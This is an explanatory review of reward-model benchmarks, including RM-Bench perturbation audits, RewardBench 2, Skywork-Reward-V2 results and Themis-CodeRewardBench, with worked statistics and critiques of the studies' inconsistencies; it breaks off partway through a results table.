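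INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B trails this Skywork model by only 1.3 points on RewardBench but by 17 points on RM-Bench, where it scores 75.4. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RM-Bench as an effective alternative to RewardBench, where scores are close to the maximum. Now that a model has scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, it is beginning to have the same problem.

### Testing for a loss of confidence

RM-Bench varies length and formatting but keeps its wording and prompts fixed. *Reward Auditor*, by Zang, Wei and colleagues, perturbs these prompts and answers in ten ways and tests whether the reward model's confidence in the chosen answer falls systematically. This test can reveal damage that doesn't show up in accuracy.

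If $M_i$ is the model's confidence on pair $i$ before the change and $M_i'$ its confidence afterwards, the loss is

$$\Delta_i = M_i - M_i'$$

Here is an invented example with six pairs.

| Pair | Confidence before | Confidence after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.57 | −0.02 |

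All twelve confidences are above 0.5, so accuracy is 100% before and after. The mean loss is 0.07. To express its size, Zang and colleagues divide it by the standard deviation of the losses, which is 0.060 here:

$$\hat e = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)} = \frac{0.07}{0.060} \approx 1.2$$

This *effect size* is large when most pairs lose a similar amount, and small when the losses are scattered around zero. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

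A loss this large could also arise by chance, and a *permutation test* estimates how often it would. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, "before" and "after" would be interchangeable labels, and each loss would be as likely to be negative as positive. Six losses can have $2^6 = 64$ combinations of signs. The observed losses add up to 0.42, and only two of the 64 combinations give a total at least that high: the observed one and the one that also makes pair 6's loss positive. The p-value is therefore 2/64, or about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

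With hundreds of pairs there are too many combinations to list, so Zang and colleagues draw $B$ of them at random. If $c$ of these give a test statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{c + 1}{B + 1}$$

Adding one to both numbers prevents a p-value of zero, which would imply more certainty than a random sample can give. The method does not require the losses to follow a bell curve, and in the study's data they often did not. It tests only for losses, so a perturbation that makes a model more confident counts as harmless.

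Testing ten perturbations at the 0.05 level also raises the risk of false alarms. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40% ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). The standard Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it counts as significant. For $L$ tests and a limit $\alpha$, it finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ of the p-values are no higher than $\alpha k / L$, and counts those results as significant.

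Zang and colleagues use a version with a different threshold for each test,

$$\hat p_i \le \frac{\alpha k}{L\, w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated probability that the perturbation has no effect. Suppose that five changes to the answers have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.024 and 0.30, and that the lowest p-value among five changes to the prompt is 0.04. The standard correction accepts three results. If the answer changes look more harmful as a group and get a weight of 0.5, while the prompt changes keep a weight of 1, the new version also accepts the result at 0.024. It still rejects the prompt change at 0.04, which a test without any correction would have accepted.

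### Twenty-six reward models under ten perturbations

Zang and colleagues audited 26 models, most of them discriminative, using ten perturbations. Five add noise to the prompt, and the other five change the form of the answers. The table shows the results for chat. A positive effect size means a loss of confidence.

| Perturbation | Models with a significant loss | Mean effect size |
|---|---|---|
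| **Prompt** | | |
| Quotation marks | 2 | 0.04 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 3 | 0.03 |
| Random username | 12 | 0.15 |
| Random web link | 13 | 0.17 |
| Typing errors | 11 | 0.14 |
| **Answers** | | |
| Synonyms | 20 | 0.24 |
| More length and detail | 4 | 0.03 |
| Markdown structure | 9 | 0.10 |
| Translation | 22 | 0.38 |
| Translation with added length and Markdown | 11 | 0.15 |

According to the paper's text, 21 of the 26 models were vulnerable to both kinds of perturbation. In the published results, 22 models had a significant loss of confidence from at least one kind, but only 15 had losses from both. The other seven had losses only when the answers changed. The four models with no significant loss were Starling-RM-34B, tulu-2-dpo-13b and two versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.

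Some individual results fit RM-Bench's own scores. SOLAR, which seemed to favour plain answers, lost far more than any other model when both answers became longer (0.77) or gained Markdown structure (0.91).

Synonyms and translation did the most harm, but it is unclear how much of this reflects a flaw in the models. Zang and colleagues say the changes to the answers alter style but preserve meaning, but they also write that synonyms and translation "alter the semantic core of the response". If the meaning changes, a fall in confidence may be correct.

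Their examples show how this can happen. One answer wrongly calls flæskesteg, a Danish pork dish, a "roast beef dish". The version with synonyms calls it a dish of roasted pork belly, which removes the mistake. In RM-Bench's chat pairs, an error of this kind makes the rejected answer worse. If rewriting corrects it, the two answers become equally good, and a perfect judge would lose confidence too. In the example for added length, a correct solution ending in "Tuesday" becomes a wrong one ending in "Wednesday".

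The translation example gives a Chinese version of an English answer. If both answers are translated but the question stays in English, a user who can't read Chinese would find neither useful. The more accurate answer should still rank higher, but there is no clear reason for the reward model's confidence to stay the same.

Synonyms and translation also had little effect on accuracy, with a median change across the 26 models of two prompts out of 129 for each. The lost confidence therefore matters mainly for reinforcement learning and hardly at all for best-of-N selection between these pairs.

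Comparisons between generative and discriminative models are also uncertain. Zang and colleagues calculated generative models' confidence from the probabilities of the two possible verdicts, and prompted only these models to ignore style, length and language. They acknowledge that the method suits models with continuous scores better than judges that only name a winner.

### Ten reward models in training

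To test whether lost confidence affects training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk in the chat audit and five with high risk. They used each to train two policies with proximal policy optimisation, both starting from the same version of Llama-3-8B. One policy trained on clean prompts, and the other trained on prompts with added noise and instructions that led it to answer in the altered styles. A language model then compared the two policies' answers on logic, accuracy and depth.

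The higher a reward model's risk, the less often its perturbed policy beat its clean one. The rank correlation between risk and win rate was −0.881, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Changes in the reward models' accuracy had a correlation of only −0.261 with win rate, which is not significant with ten models. Zang and colleagues conclude that lost confidence predicts training results much better than lost accuracy does.

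The correlation is strong partly because the models were chosen from the two ends of the scale. If all five high-risk models did worse than all five low-risk ones, but the order within each group was random, the rank correlation would still average −0.76. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two groups differ, but much weaker evidence that the measure can rank reward models with moderate risk.

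Zang and colleagues measured risk on RM-Bench's 129 chat prompts and report training the policies on the same set, so the result may not carry over to other prompts or domains. The paper is also inconsistent about the judge. It is GPT-4o in the main text, but according to the appendix, GPT-5 judged answers to 100 prompts.

The study also labels the accuracy figures as improvements, but the figure for SOLAR with extra spaces in the prompt is 0.57. A gain of 57 points is hard to believe, since SOLAR averaged 78.6% on RM-Bench's chat pairs in 2024. At least some of the "improvements" may be losses, which makes the comparison between accuracy and lost confidence harder to trust.

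Even at face value, the experiment does not show which reward model trains the best policy. It compares each perturbed policy only with its clean counterpart, so a reward model that barely improves the policy could still have a high win rate because there is little improvement for noise to undo. The audit has the same limitation. A developer who used it alone to choose between Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and tulu-2-dpo-13b would pick tulu-2-dpo-13b, which had no significant losses in chat, while the Skywork model had them under six of the ten perturbations. Yet the Skywork model is much more accurate, with an overall RM-Bench score of 92.8 compared with 63.8.

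### Are mathematics and code stable or fragile?

Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in objective domains (mathematics and code) and brittle in subjective ones. The labels "objective" and "subjective" fit poorly, because the correct choice in RM-Bench's chat pairs depends on facts, but the difference between domains is large. Each row of the table covers 26 models under ten perturbations, or 260 tests.

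| Items | Models with at least one significant loss | Significant losses out of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 22 | 107 |
| RM-Bench, safety, harmless prompts | 21 | 113 |
| RM-Bench, safety, harmful prompts | 19 | 90 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 10 | 28 |
| RM-Bench, code | 8 | 16 |

The counts for mathematics are low because the effects were small, not because there was too little data. With 529 prompts, an effect size of about 0.07 is enough for significance before the correction, whereas the 129 chat prompts require about 0.14.

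This seems to contradict reWordBench, where Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 11 points after a change of format in mathematics and 59 points after misleading comments were added to code. Differences in the kind of change probably explain most of the disagreement. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* notes that the reWordBench changes target parts of RewardBench where a specific artefact may bias reward models. Those changes also treat the two answers differently, whereas Zang and colleagues rewrote both in the same way.

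When a reward model scores an attractive style higher, the bonus cancels out if both answers have that style, but it can reverse their order if only the rejected answer has it, as with the swapped boxes in reWordBench. A model with a strong style bias can therefore look stable if every change applies to both answers.

On RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had no significant loss in mathematics or code under any of the ten perturbations. But it scored only 28.4% and 30.7% on the hard comparisons in these domains, where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. The audit's finding of robustness therefore does not extend to such comparisons, and a policy can easily create them during training by making its wrong answers longer and better formatted.

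The choice of measure explains less, because confidence reacts to smaller changes than accuracy does, so measuring it should make mathematics look more fragile, not more stable. The choice of measure may help explain why chat looks so fragile in the audit, since synonyms and translation shifted confidence there with little effect on accuracy.

Another possibility is that many models' confidence was already low before the perturbations. If a perturbation reduced a model to guessing, its average confidence would fall to about 0.5. A model that started at 0.90 would lose 0.40, but one that started at 0.55 would lose only 0.05. RM-Bench's mathematics and code pairs were hard enough in 2024 that many models scored not far above chance.

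The published scores support this idea. Thirteen of the audited models are also among the twenty with the highest RM-Bench scores in 2024. Of these thirteen, the five most accurate in mathematics are the same five that had significant losses there. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because only 0.2 points separated the fifth and sixth models and the five include two pairs of closely related models. The much stronger Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which also had more accuracy to lose, had significant losses under five perturbations in mathematics and four in code.

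But a low starting point cannot be the whole explanation, because the same thirteen models averaged 66% in chat and 61% in mathematics, a small difference. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 was slightly more accurate in mathematics (63%) than in chat (61%), yet translation had an effect of 0.14 on its confidence in mathematics and 0.55 in chat. Part of the reason may be that numbers, formulas and program code have no synonyms and need no translation, so the details that make a solution right or wrong survive the rewriting. In chat, changing a single word can remove the error. Similarly, the smallest drops after translation in M-RewardBench were in reasoning.

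*RMGAP* (2026) suggests that ordinary differences in style are also harder for reward models to detect in reasoning. The benchmark keeps correctness the same and tests whether models can follow different stylistic preferences. The best discriminative model chose correctly in 65.85% of reasoning pairs, about 7 points lower than in chat or safety. The paper attributes this to derivations and code explanations leaving less room for variation. If so, mild restyling would also shift scores less in these domains, as it did in the audit. The explanation does not cover larger differences in length and formatting, which models respond to strongly in RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

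The audit itself provides the best evidence that reward models are not stable on mathematics in general. Zang and colleagues repeated it with the mathematics prompts of RewardBench 2, using the same 26 models and ten perturbations. At least one significant loss occurred in 21 models, compared with 10 on RM-Bench, and the number of significant losses rose from 28 to 96, nearly as many as in RM-Bench's chat domain. Two models' results look unreliable. ArmoRM has identical effect sizes on the two sets of problems for eight of the ten perturbations, which suggests a copying error, and an effect of just 0.011 for Qwen3-8B is marked as significant. Without these two models, 19 of 24 have a significant loss on RewardBench 2 and 9 of 24 on RM-Bench, so the difference remains.

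## RewardBench 2: new prompts and four answers to choose from

The mathematics prompts that caused so many losses in that audit come from RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025. reWordBench, M-RewardBench and RM-Bench all build on the original RewardBench's prompts, so a reward model tuned to those prompts could have an advantage on all three. RewardBench 2 uses different prompts, but it also has four answers instead of two and adds kinds of task that the original lacked, so a lower score on it can have several causes.

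### Where the prompts and labels come from

About 70% of the 1,865 items start from unpublished prompts that people had typed to a chatbot and agreed to share. Most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from the tests that developers run on finished language models, which risks contamination. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty widely used evaluations and made sure none overlapped. This protection is temporary, because anyone can now train on the published dataset.

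| Domain | Items | Chosen answer against rejected answers | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An accurate answer against three with errors | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys an added constraint against three that break it | A program that checks the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | A correct solution against three wrong ones | A majority vote among models' solutions, then a manual check of every item |
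| Safety | 450 | A full or partial refusal against three answers that comply | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the prompt against three answers to slightly altered prompts | The method itself, which the team checked as a whole |
| Ties | 102 | Several correct answers against several wrong ones | Manual |

In Factuality, GPT-4o labeled answers as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This removes many doubtful labels, but it would not remove errors that both models missed, and a reward model that tends to miss the same errors has an advantage. Some of the wrong answers come from models instructed to include subtle errors, while others contain mistakes that models made unprompted. The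 unprompted mistakes were harder for reward models to detect.

The constraints in precise instruction following include putting an emoji at the end of every sentence and avoiding the letter "u". It isn't obvious whether a poor answer that obeys such a rule is better than a good one that breaks it. The team therefore took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, so that their general quality would be similar. They also dropped constraints that ruin the text, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

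The answers come from 20 language models and some human writers. This variety matters because a reward model tends to favour answers from the language model it was built from. Malik and colleagues tested this on 977 prompts with answers from eight models. Reward models built from Llama, for example, ranked Llama's answers slightly higher than other reward models did, and the preference remained when the reward models compared had the same training data.

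### Scoring equally good answers

The Ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green.

The score combines two conditions. If $C$ is the set of correct answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones, the first is that every correct answer beats every wrong one:

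$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) > \max_{y \in W} r(x,y)$$

The second is that the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones:

$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \max_{y \in W} r(x,y) \;>\; \max_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \min_{y \in C} r(x,y)$$

Here are three invented reward models and four of the possible answers.

| Model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Gap to the wrong answer | Spread among correct answers | Conditions met |
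|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Both |
| B | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | First only |
| C | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 2.8 | Neither |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but they would train a policy differently. With model B, a policy gains 0.4 points by correcting "brown" to "violet" and 2.1 by changing "violet" to "red". Training with model B would therefore push the policy more toward always answering "red" than away from wrong answers.

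Random scores almost never meet the first condition. Some prompts have 20 or more answers, according to the benchmark's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. If seven of 20 answers are correct, a random order has a 1 in 77,520 chance of putting all seven on top.

Generative models rate each answer in this domain separately, from 1 to 10, and tend to give many answers the same rating. This helps here, because a model that gives every correct colour a 10 and every wrong one a 1 meets both conditions. In the other domains, an equal top rating for two answers earns only half a point, so Malik and colleagues also asked generative models to pick the best of the four answers directly, and reported the higher score.

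### Scores by domain

The final score is the plain average of the six domains. The table summarises the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list.

| Domain | Median accuracy | Corrected for chance | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.2 | 0.68 | 87.2 (LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b) |
| Precise instruction following | 45.0 | 0.27 | 66.3 (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Mathematics | 70.5 | 0.61 | 89.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
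| Safety | 92.2 | 0.90 | 96.9 (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2) |
| Focus | 94.2 | 0.92 | 98.4 (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Ties | 81.1 | – | 90.6 (LMUnit-llama3.1-70b) |

According to the paper's introduction, leading models score below 40% on precise instruction following and below 70% on mathematics. The paper's table includes stronger models, but 13 of the 21 still score between 35% and 47% on precise instruction following, where guessing would score 25%.

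Small score differences in this domain are unreliable because, with only 160 prompts, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The domain counts as much towards the overall average as Focus, which has three times as many prompts. The margin on that average is roughly 2 points for a model such as INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. Five models have averages between 75.8 and 76.7, so their order is uncertain.

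A reward model's score in mathematics depends heavily on the language model it is built from. Malik and colleagues built one from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that scored 71.6%, while one they built from Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times larger, scored 69.9%. They link this to the Qwen models' strength in mathematics, which fits the relation Du and colleagues reported between solving problems and judging solutions.

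### What the fall of 20 points consists of

Malik and colleagues report a 20-point drop, and the next table helps show how much of it comes from the four-answer format. It excludes Ties, which has no fixed chance level, and covers four outside models and one of the team's own. The outside models' RewardBench scores come from Liu and colleagues. The last column shows the lowest score that could result from adding two wrong answers as easy to reject as those in RewardBench, which assumes that no two errors fall on the same item.

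| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2, five domains | Both, corrected for chance | Lowest score from extra answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 74.5 | 0.90 → 0.66 | 85.3 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 71.7 | 0.90 → 0.62 | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 74.0 | 0.89 → 0.65 | 82.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.7 | 0.93 → 0.80 | 89.2 |
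| Malik and colleagues' model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.9 | 72.1 | 0.78 → 0.63 | 66.7 |

The scores drop by about as much after correcting for chance, so the lower odds of guessing correctly do not explain the drops. Having to score the correct answer above three others could explain about half of the drop for the first three models, but the other 9 to 13 points must have another cause. For the team's own model, it could explain the whole drop.

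*Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on RewardBench 2 with answers compared in pairs. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 93.9% on RewardBench and 79.7% on RewardBench 2 in this pairwise form. Its standard RewardBench 2 score, which includes Ties, is 71.8%, about 22 points below its RewardBench score. About 14 of those points were therefore lost even with two answers at a time. The two studies may weight the items differently, so the split is approximate.

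Most of the remaining difficulty comes from the new tasks. INF-ORM scored 96.4% in Safety and 90.3% in Focus, close to its RewardBench average, even though both domains use different prompts and four answers. It scored 74.1% in Factuality, 69.9% in mathematics and 41.9% in precise instruction following. Precise instruction following, which RewardBench did not test separately, accounts for more than half of the model's total drop from that average across the five domains. In mathematics, the old score was also too high a baseline, because the format of RewardBench's solutions gave away the right answer.

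### Signs of tuning to the old benchmark

Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlated less closely for outside models than for their own, and suggested that outside developers had tuned their models to RewardBench. This finding is weaker than it looks. The correlation is 0.97 for 17 of the team's models, but three of these were trained on deliberately reversed labels and scored very low on both benchmarks. Without those three, the correlation is 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the eight older open models in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. Those eight also all scored between 89 and 95.1 on RewardBench, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation even without tuning.

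The team's training experiments are more informative. The team trained reward models from five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o. The Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs, which its developers selected to produce high scores on 2024 benchmarks. The table averages the best result for each of the five language models.

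| Domain | Tulu data | Skywork data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 73.7 | 89.0 | +15.3 |
| Safety | 81.9 | 88.7 | +6.8 |
| Ties | 57.6 | 59.9 | +2.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 36.1 | 37.1 | +1.0 |
| Mathematics | 63.2 | 63.0 | −0.2 |
| Factuality | 72.8 | 61.9 | −10.9 |

The Skywork data helped most in Focus and Safety, which continue two of RewardBench's categories. Focus, like much of Chat Hard, uses wrong answers that respond to a slightly different prompt. In Factuality, which is new, the Skywork data did much worse. One would expect this pattern from training data selected with the old benchmark in mind. However, GPT-4o labelled the Tulu pairs and helped label the Factuality items, so part of the Tulu models' lead in Factuality may come from agreement with GPT-4o.

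Such tuning seems to leave gaps in coverage rather than do lasting harm. The five models averaged 74.8% in Factuality and 86.3% in Focus when trained on both collections together.

The leading models' success on RewardBench was also real. INF-ORM scored 8 points higher than GPT-4o on the old benchmark and 12 points higher on the new one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general-purpose models not built for reward-model leaderboards, also fell by about 20 points. They started lower, at 87% and 84%, so the extra answers could explain more of their fall.

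### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the judges of 2026

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in Malik and colleagues' table, 84.1. Liu and colleagues trained it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so its lead must come mainly from the data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, people labelled a small part of these with the help of search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples. After each round, the team looked for new pairs resembling those that the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, automatic checks filtered the rest, which left 26 million pairs for training.

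How the pairs were selected mattered more than how many there were. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs beat the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM on the average of six benchmarks. Filtering by language models without human examples raised the average by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

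An experimental version also learned from pairs the filter had rejected, with their labels reversed. It scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2, with 83.1% in mathematics and 67.8% in precise instruction following.

Generative judges have matched these scores, though comparisons need care. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a page of judging instructions for each domain. A language model wrote the instructions based on 100 of the benchmark's items from that domain, and the team tested them on the remaining items.

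| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, standard prompt | With judging instructions | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.1 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 45.0 | 76.1 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 70.7 | 84.7 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 68.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.4 |
| *Average* | 68.3 | 86.8 | 84.7 |

The judge gained 18.5 points without any training. Most of its 28-point rise in Safety probably came from applying different standards for refusal rather than from greater ability. The benchmark's labels depend on its designers' decisions about when a model should refuse, and a judge with different standards loses points until it learns theirs. RewardBench 2 therefore partly measures agreement with its designers' rules, and DeepSeek had an advantage because its instructions were based on the benchmark's own examples. The result for precise instructions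 is also less certain than it appears, because only 60 prompts remained for the test.

Instructions do not always help. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own criteria for each prompt before judging, its average fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. Yue and colleagues found that the criteria often missed what distinguished the answers, because the model wrote them after reading only the question.

Zhang and colleagues report pairwise accuracies of 92.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 91.1% for Gemini-3-Flash. A model with 92.1% pairwise accuracy could score anywhere from 76% to 92% if the four-answer score were calculated from the same judgments. These results predate the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, so higher accuracies are probably possible.

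### Does the same model lead everywhere?

Liu and colleagues tested their models on seven benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, the human-preference part of PPE, the correctness part of PPE, RMB and JudgeBench. The human-preference part of PPE uses people's votes between chatbot answers, and the correctness part uses checkable answers in areas such as mathematics, science and code. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes PPE as covering 12 metrics and 12 domains. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, with preference labels from language models, and includes items where the chosen answer must beat several others. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

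| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RMB | PPE, correctness | PPE, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 77.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 81.2 | 75.1 | 70.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 78.1 | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
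| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 73.8 | 67.1 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 64.7 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 67.3 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads in every column. Its accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons is 86.5%, compared with 54.0% for INF-ORM. Public preference data might overlap with some of these benchmarks, but RewardBench 2 appeared only after much of the team's experimental work, and the Skywork model still leads INF-ORM by 10 points on its five accuracy domains. The underlying language model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B learned from the same pairs, but the Llama version averages 6.5 points higher.

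Judges that reason at length can outscore the Skywork model. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% at low reasoning effort and 86.2% at high effort, compared with 80.0% for the Skywork model. At high effort, o3-mini got every coding pair and 89.8% of the reasoning pairs right, while the Skywork model got 78.6% and 75.5%. The Skywork model did better on knowledge, 76.6% to 67.5%, and slightly better on mathematics. Longer reasoning seems to help most when a judge can work through the problem, and less when it lacks a fact.

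Below the top of the ranking, the order depends heavily on the benchmark. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model beats INF-ORM on five of the seven benchmarks but loses on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Most of its 8-point deficit on RewardBench 2 comes from the Ties domain, where it scored 48.7 and INF-ORM scored 86.2. Across the other five domains, INF-ORM leads by an average of only 2 points. The smaller model may therefore judge correctness almost as well but give very uneven scores to equally good answers.

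Later comparisons show similar reversals. Among the open models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 came first on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, their own generative model, Mix-GRM, came first on RM-Bench and PPE, and FARE-8B came first on RMB. They describe Mix-GRM as the new state of the art, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. Of the two proprietary-scale judges they list for reference, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RMB, while Gemini-3-Flash scored higher on RM-Bench and PPE.

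*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models on all of these benchmarks except the original RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B came first on every one. QRM-Gemma-2-27B tied for second on RewardBench 2 with 76.7, but scored 52.3 on PPE's human preferences, barely above chance, and 53.4 on RMB. The paper does not explain this gap. Overfitting could be the cause, but so could an error in running the model, especially since a smaller QRM model also gave strange results in reWordBench.

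The same table shows that a mismatch in scoring can reverse a ranking. The new model, DRM, which estimates a distribution of scores for each answer, gets 78.0 on RMB against GPT-4o's 73.8. But DRM's figure seems to cover only pairs of answers, while GPT-4o's also appears to include the harder items with several rejected answers. On those items alone, DRM averages 63.5 and GPT-4o 66.1.

The same model can receive quite different scores on the same benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 64.7 on RM-Bench in the comparison by Liu and colleagues and 72.4 in the one by Zhang and colleagues. In the comparison with the lower score, the model was less accurate on easy comparisons (70.5%) than on normal ones (74.2%), which is odd because its previous version scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 74.7% on normal ones. If the easy score is a mistake, the corrected average would be about 6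 points higher. Wang and colleagues used the uncorrected figure in their own table.

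## Themis-CodeRewardBench: code judged on more than correctness

RewardBench 2 has no domain for code, and developers who train language models to program often don't use a reward model. Instead, they run the model's program on test inputs and reward it when the outputs are right. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) argues that such tests can supply only part of the reward, and introduces a benchmark to cover the rest. Themis-CodeRewardBench contains 8,866 pairs of programs in eight languages. The programs in each pair differ on one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability (which includes ease of maintenance) or security.

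### What running a program leaves out

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Aletheia* that self-contained programs with tests are scarce even in curated collections of competition problems. Language models can write more tests, but many methods treat whatever output several generated programs or tests agree on as correct, so a shared mistake can end up in the test. Ye, Liu and colleagues, whose separate project is also called *Themis*, found that weak tests reward both wrong programs and correct but inefficient ones, and that both errors harm training.

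The program also has to run on its own. Most real code depends on other files and libraries, so testing one function from a large application means recreating those dependencies first. Languages such as Rust, Go and Swift make this harder because they compile whole modules together.

Even good tests check only outputs. A function that pastes a user's text straight into a database query can pass every test and still let an attacker read the whole database. Developers can measure speed, but they get noisy timings unless they control the machine closely. Programs that scan code for security flaws mostly look for known patterns, and they miss flaws that depend on other parts of the software.

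A reward model needs only a program's text, so in principle it can score any program on any criterion. Earlier benchmarks barely tested this. RewardBench covers six languages, so Paul and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that earlier benchmarks' code items consist entirely of correct and buggy Python solutions. But RewardBench's 984 code pairs repeat the same 164 short problems in each language, and the wrong answer always contains a planted bug. Many reward models now score above 95% on such pairs.

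### Pairs from contests and from GitHub

About three-fifths of the new benchmark's pairs come from existing datasets. Paul and colleagues collected the rest from GitHub.

| Criterion | Pairs | Newly collected from GitHub | Main other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4,778 | 825 | Contest programs before and after a repair |
| Speed | 1,309 | 238 | Slower and faster contest programs |
| Memory use | 289 | 252 | Code changes that people checked |
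| Readability | 1,499 | 1,371 | Code changes checked with the analysis tool CodeQL |
| Security | 991 | 769 | Insecure programs that language models repaired |

The overall score is an average over pairs, so correctness makes up 54% of it and memory use only 3%.

Each GitHub pair is one file before and after a programmer changed it, and the newer version is the chosen answer. Paul and colleagues trained a classifier for each criterion to find relevant changes. They kept only changes that a project's maintainers had accepted and not later reversed, in projects with at least 15 stars and five contributors. Several language models then had to agree that the change had a single clear purpose. Finally, a language model wrote a request that either version could answer.

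These labels can be wrong in several ways. Maintainers sometimes accept changes that turn out to be useless or harmful, and a change that speeds up one program may slow down another that handles different data. Readability is partly a matter of taste, and language models help judge it in this benchmark. Paul and colleagues do not report how often programmers agree with the labels.

The written requests are another problem. Paul and colleagues told the language model to write them so that a competent programmer could arrive at either version "with equal likelihood". That makes sense for readability. But if the old version crashed on an empty list, a neutral request may not mention empty lists, and the reward model has to infer that they matter.

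### Where good judges of correctness fail

Paul and colleagues tested more than 40 existing reward models, all with public weights. The table shows ten of them, followed by three of the team's own.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | | | | | | |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
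| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
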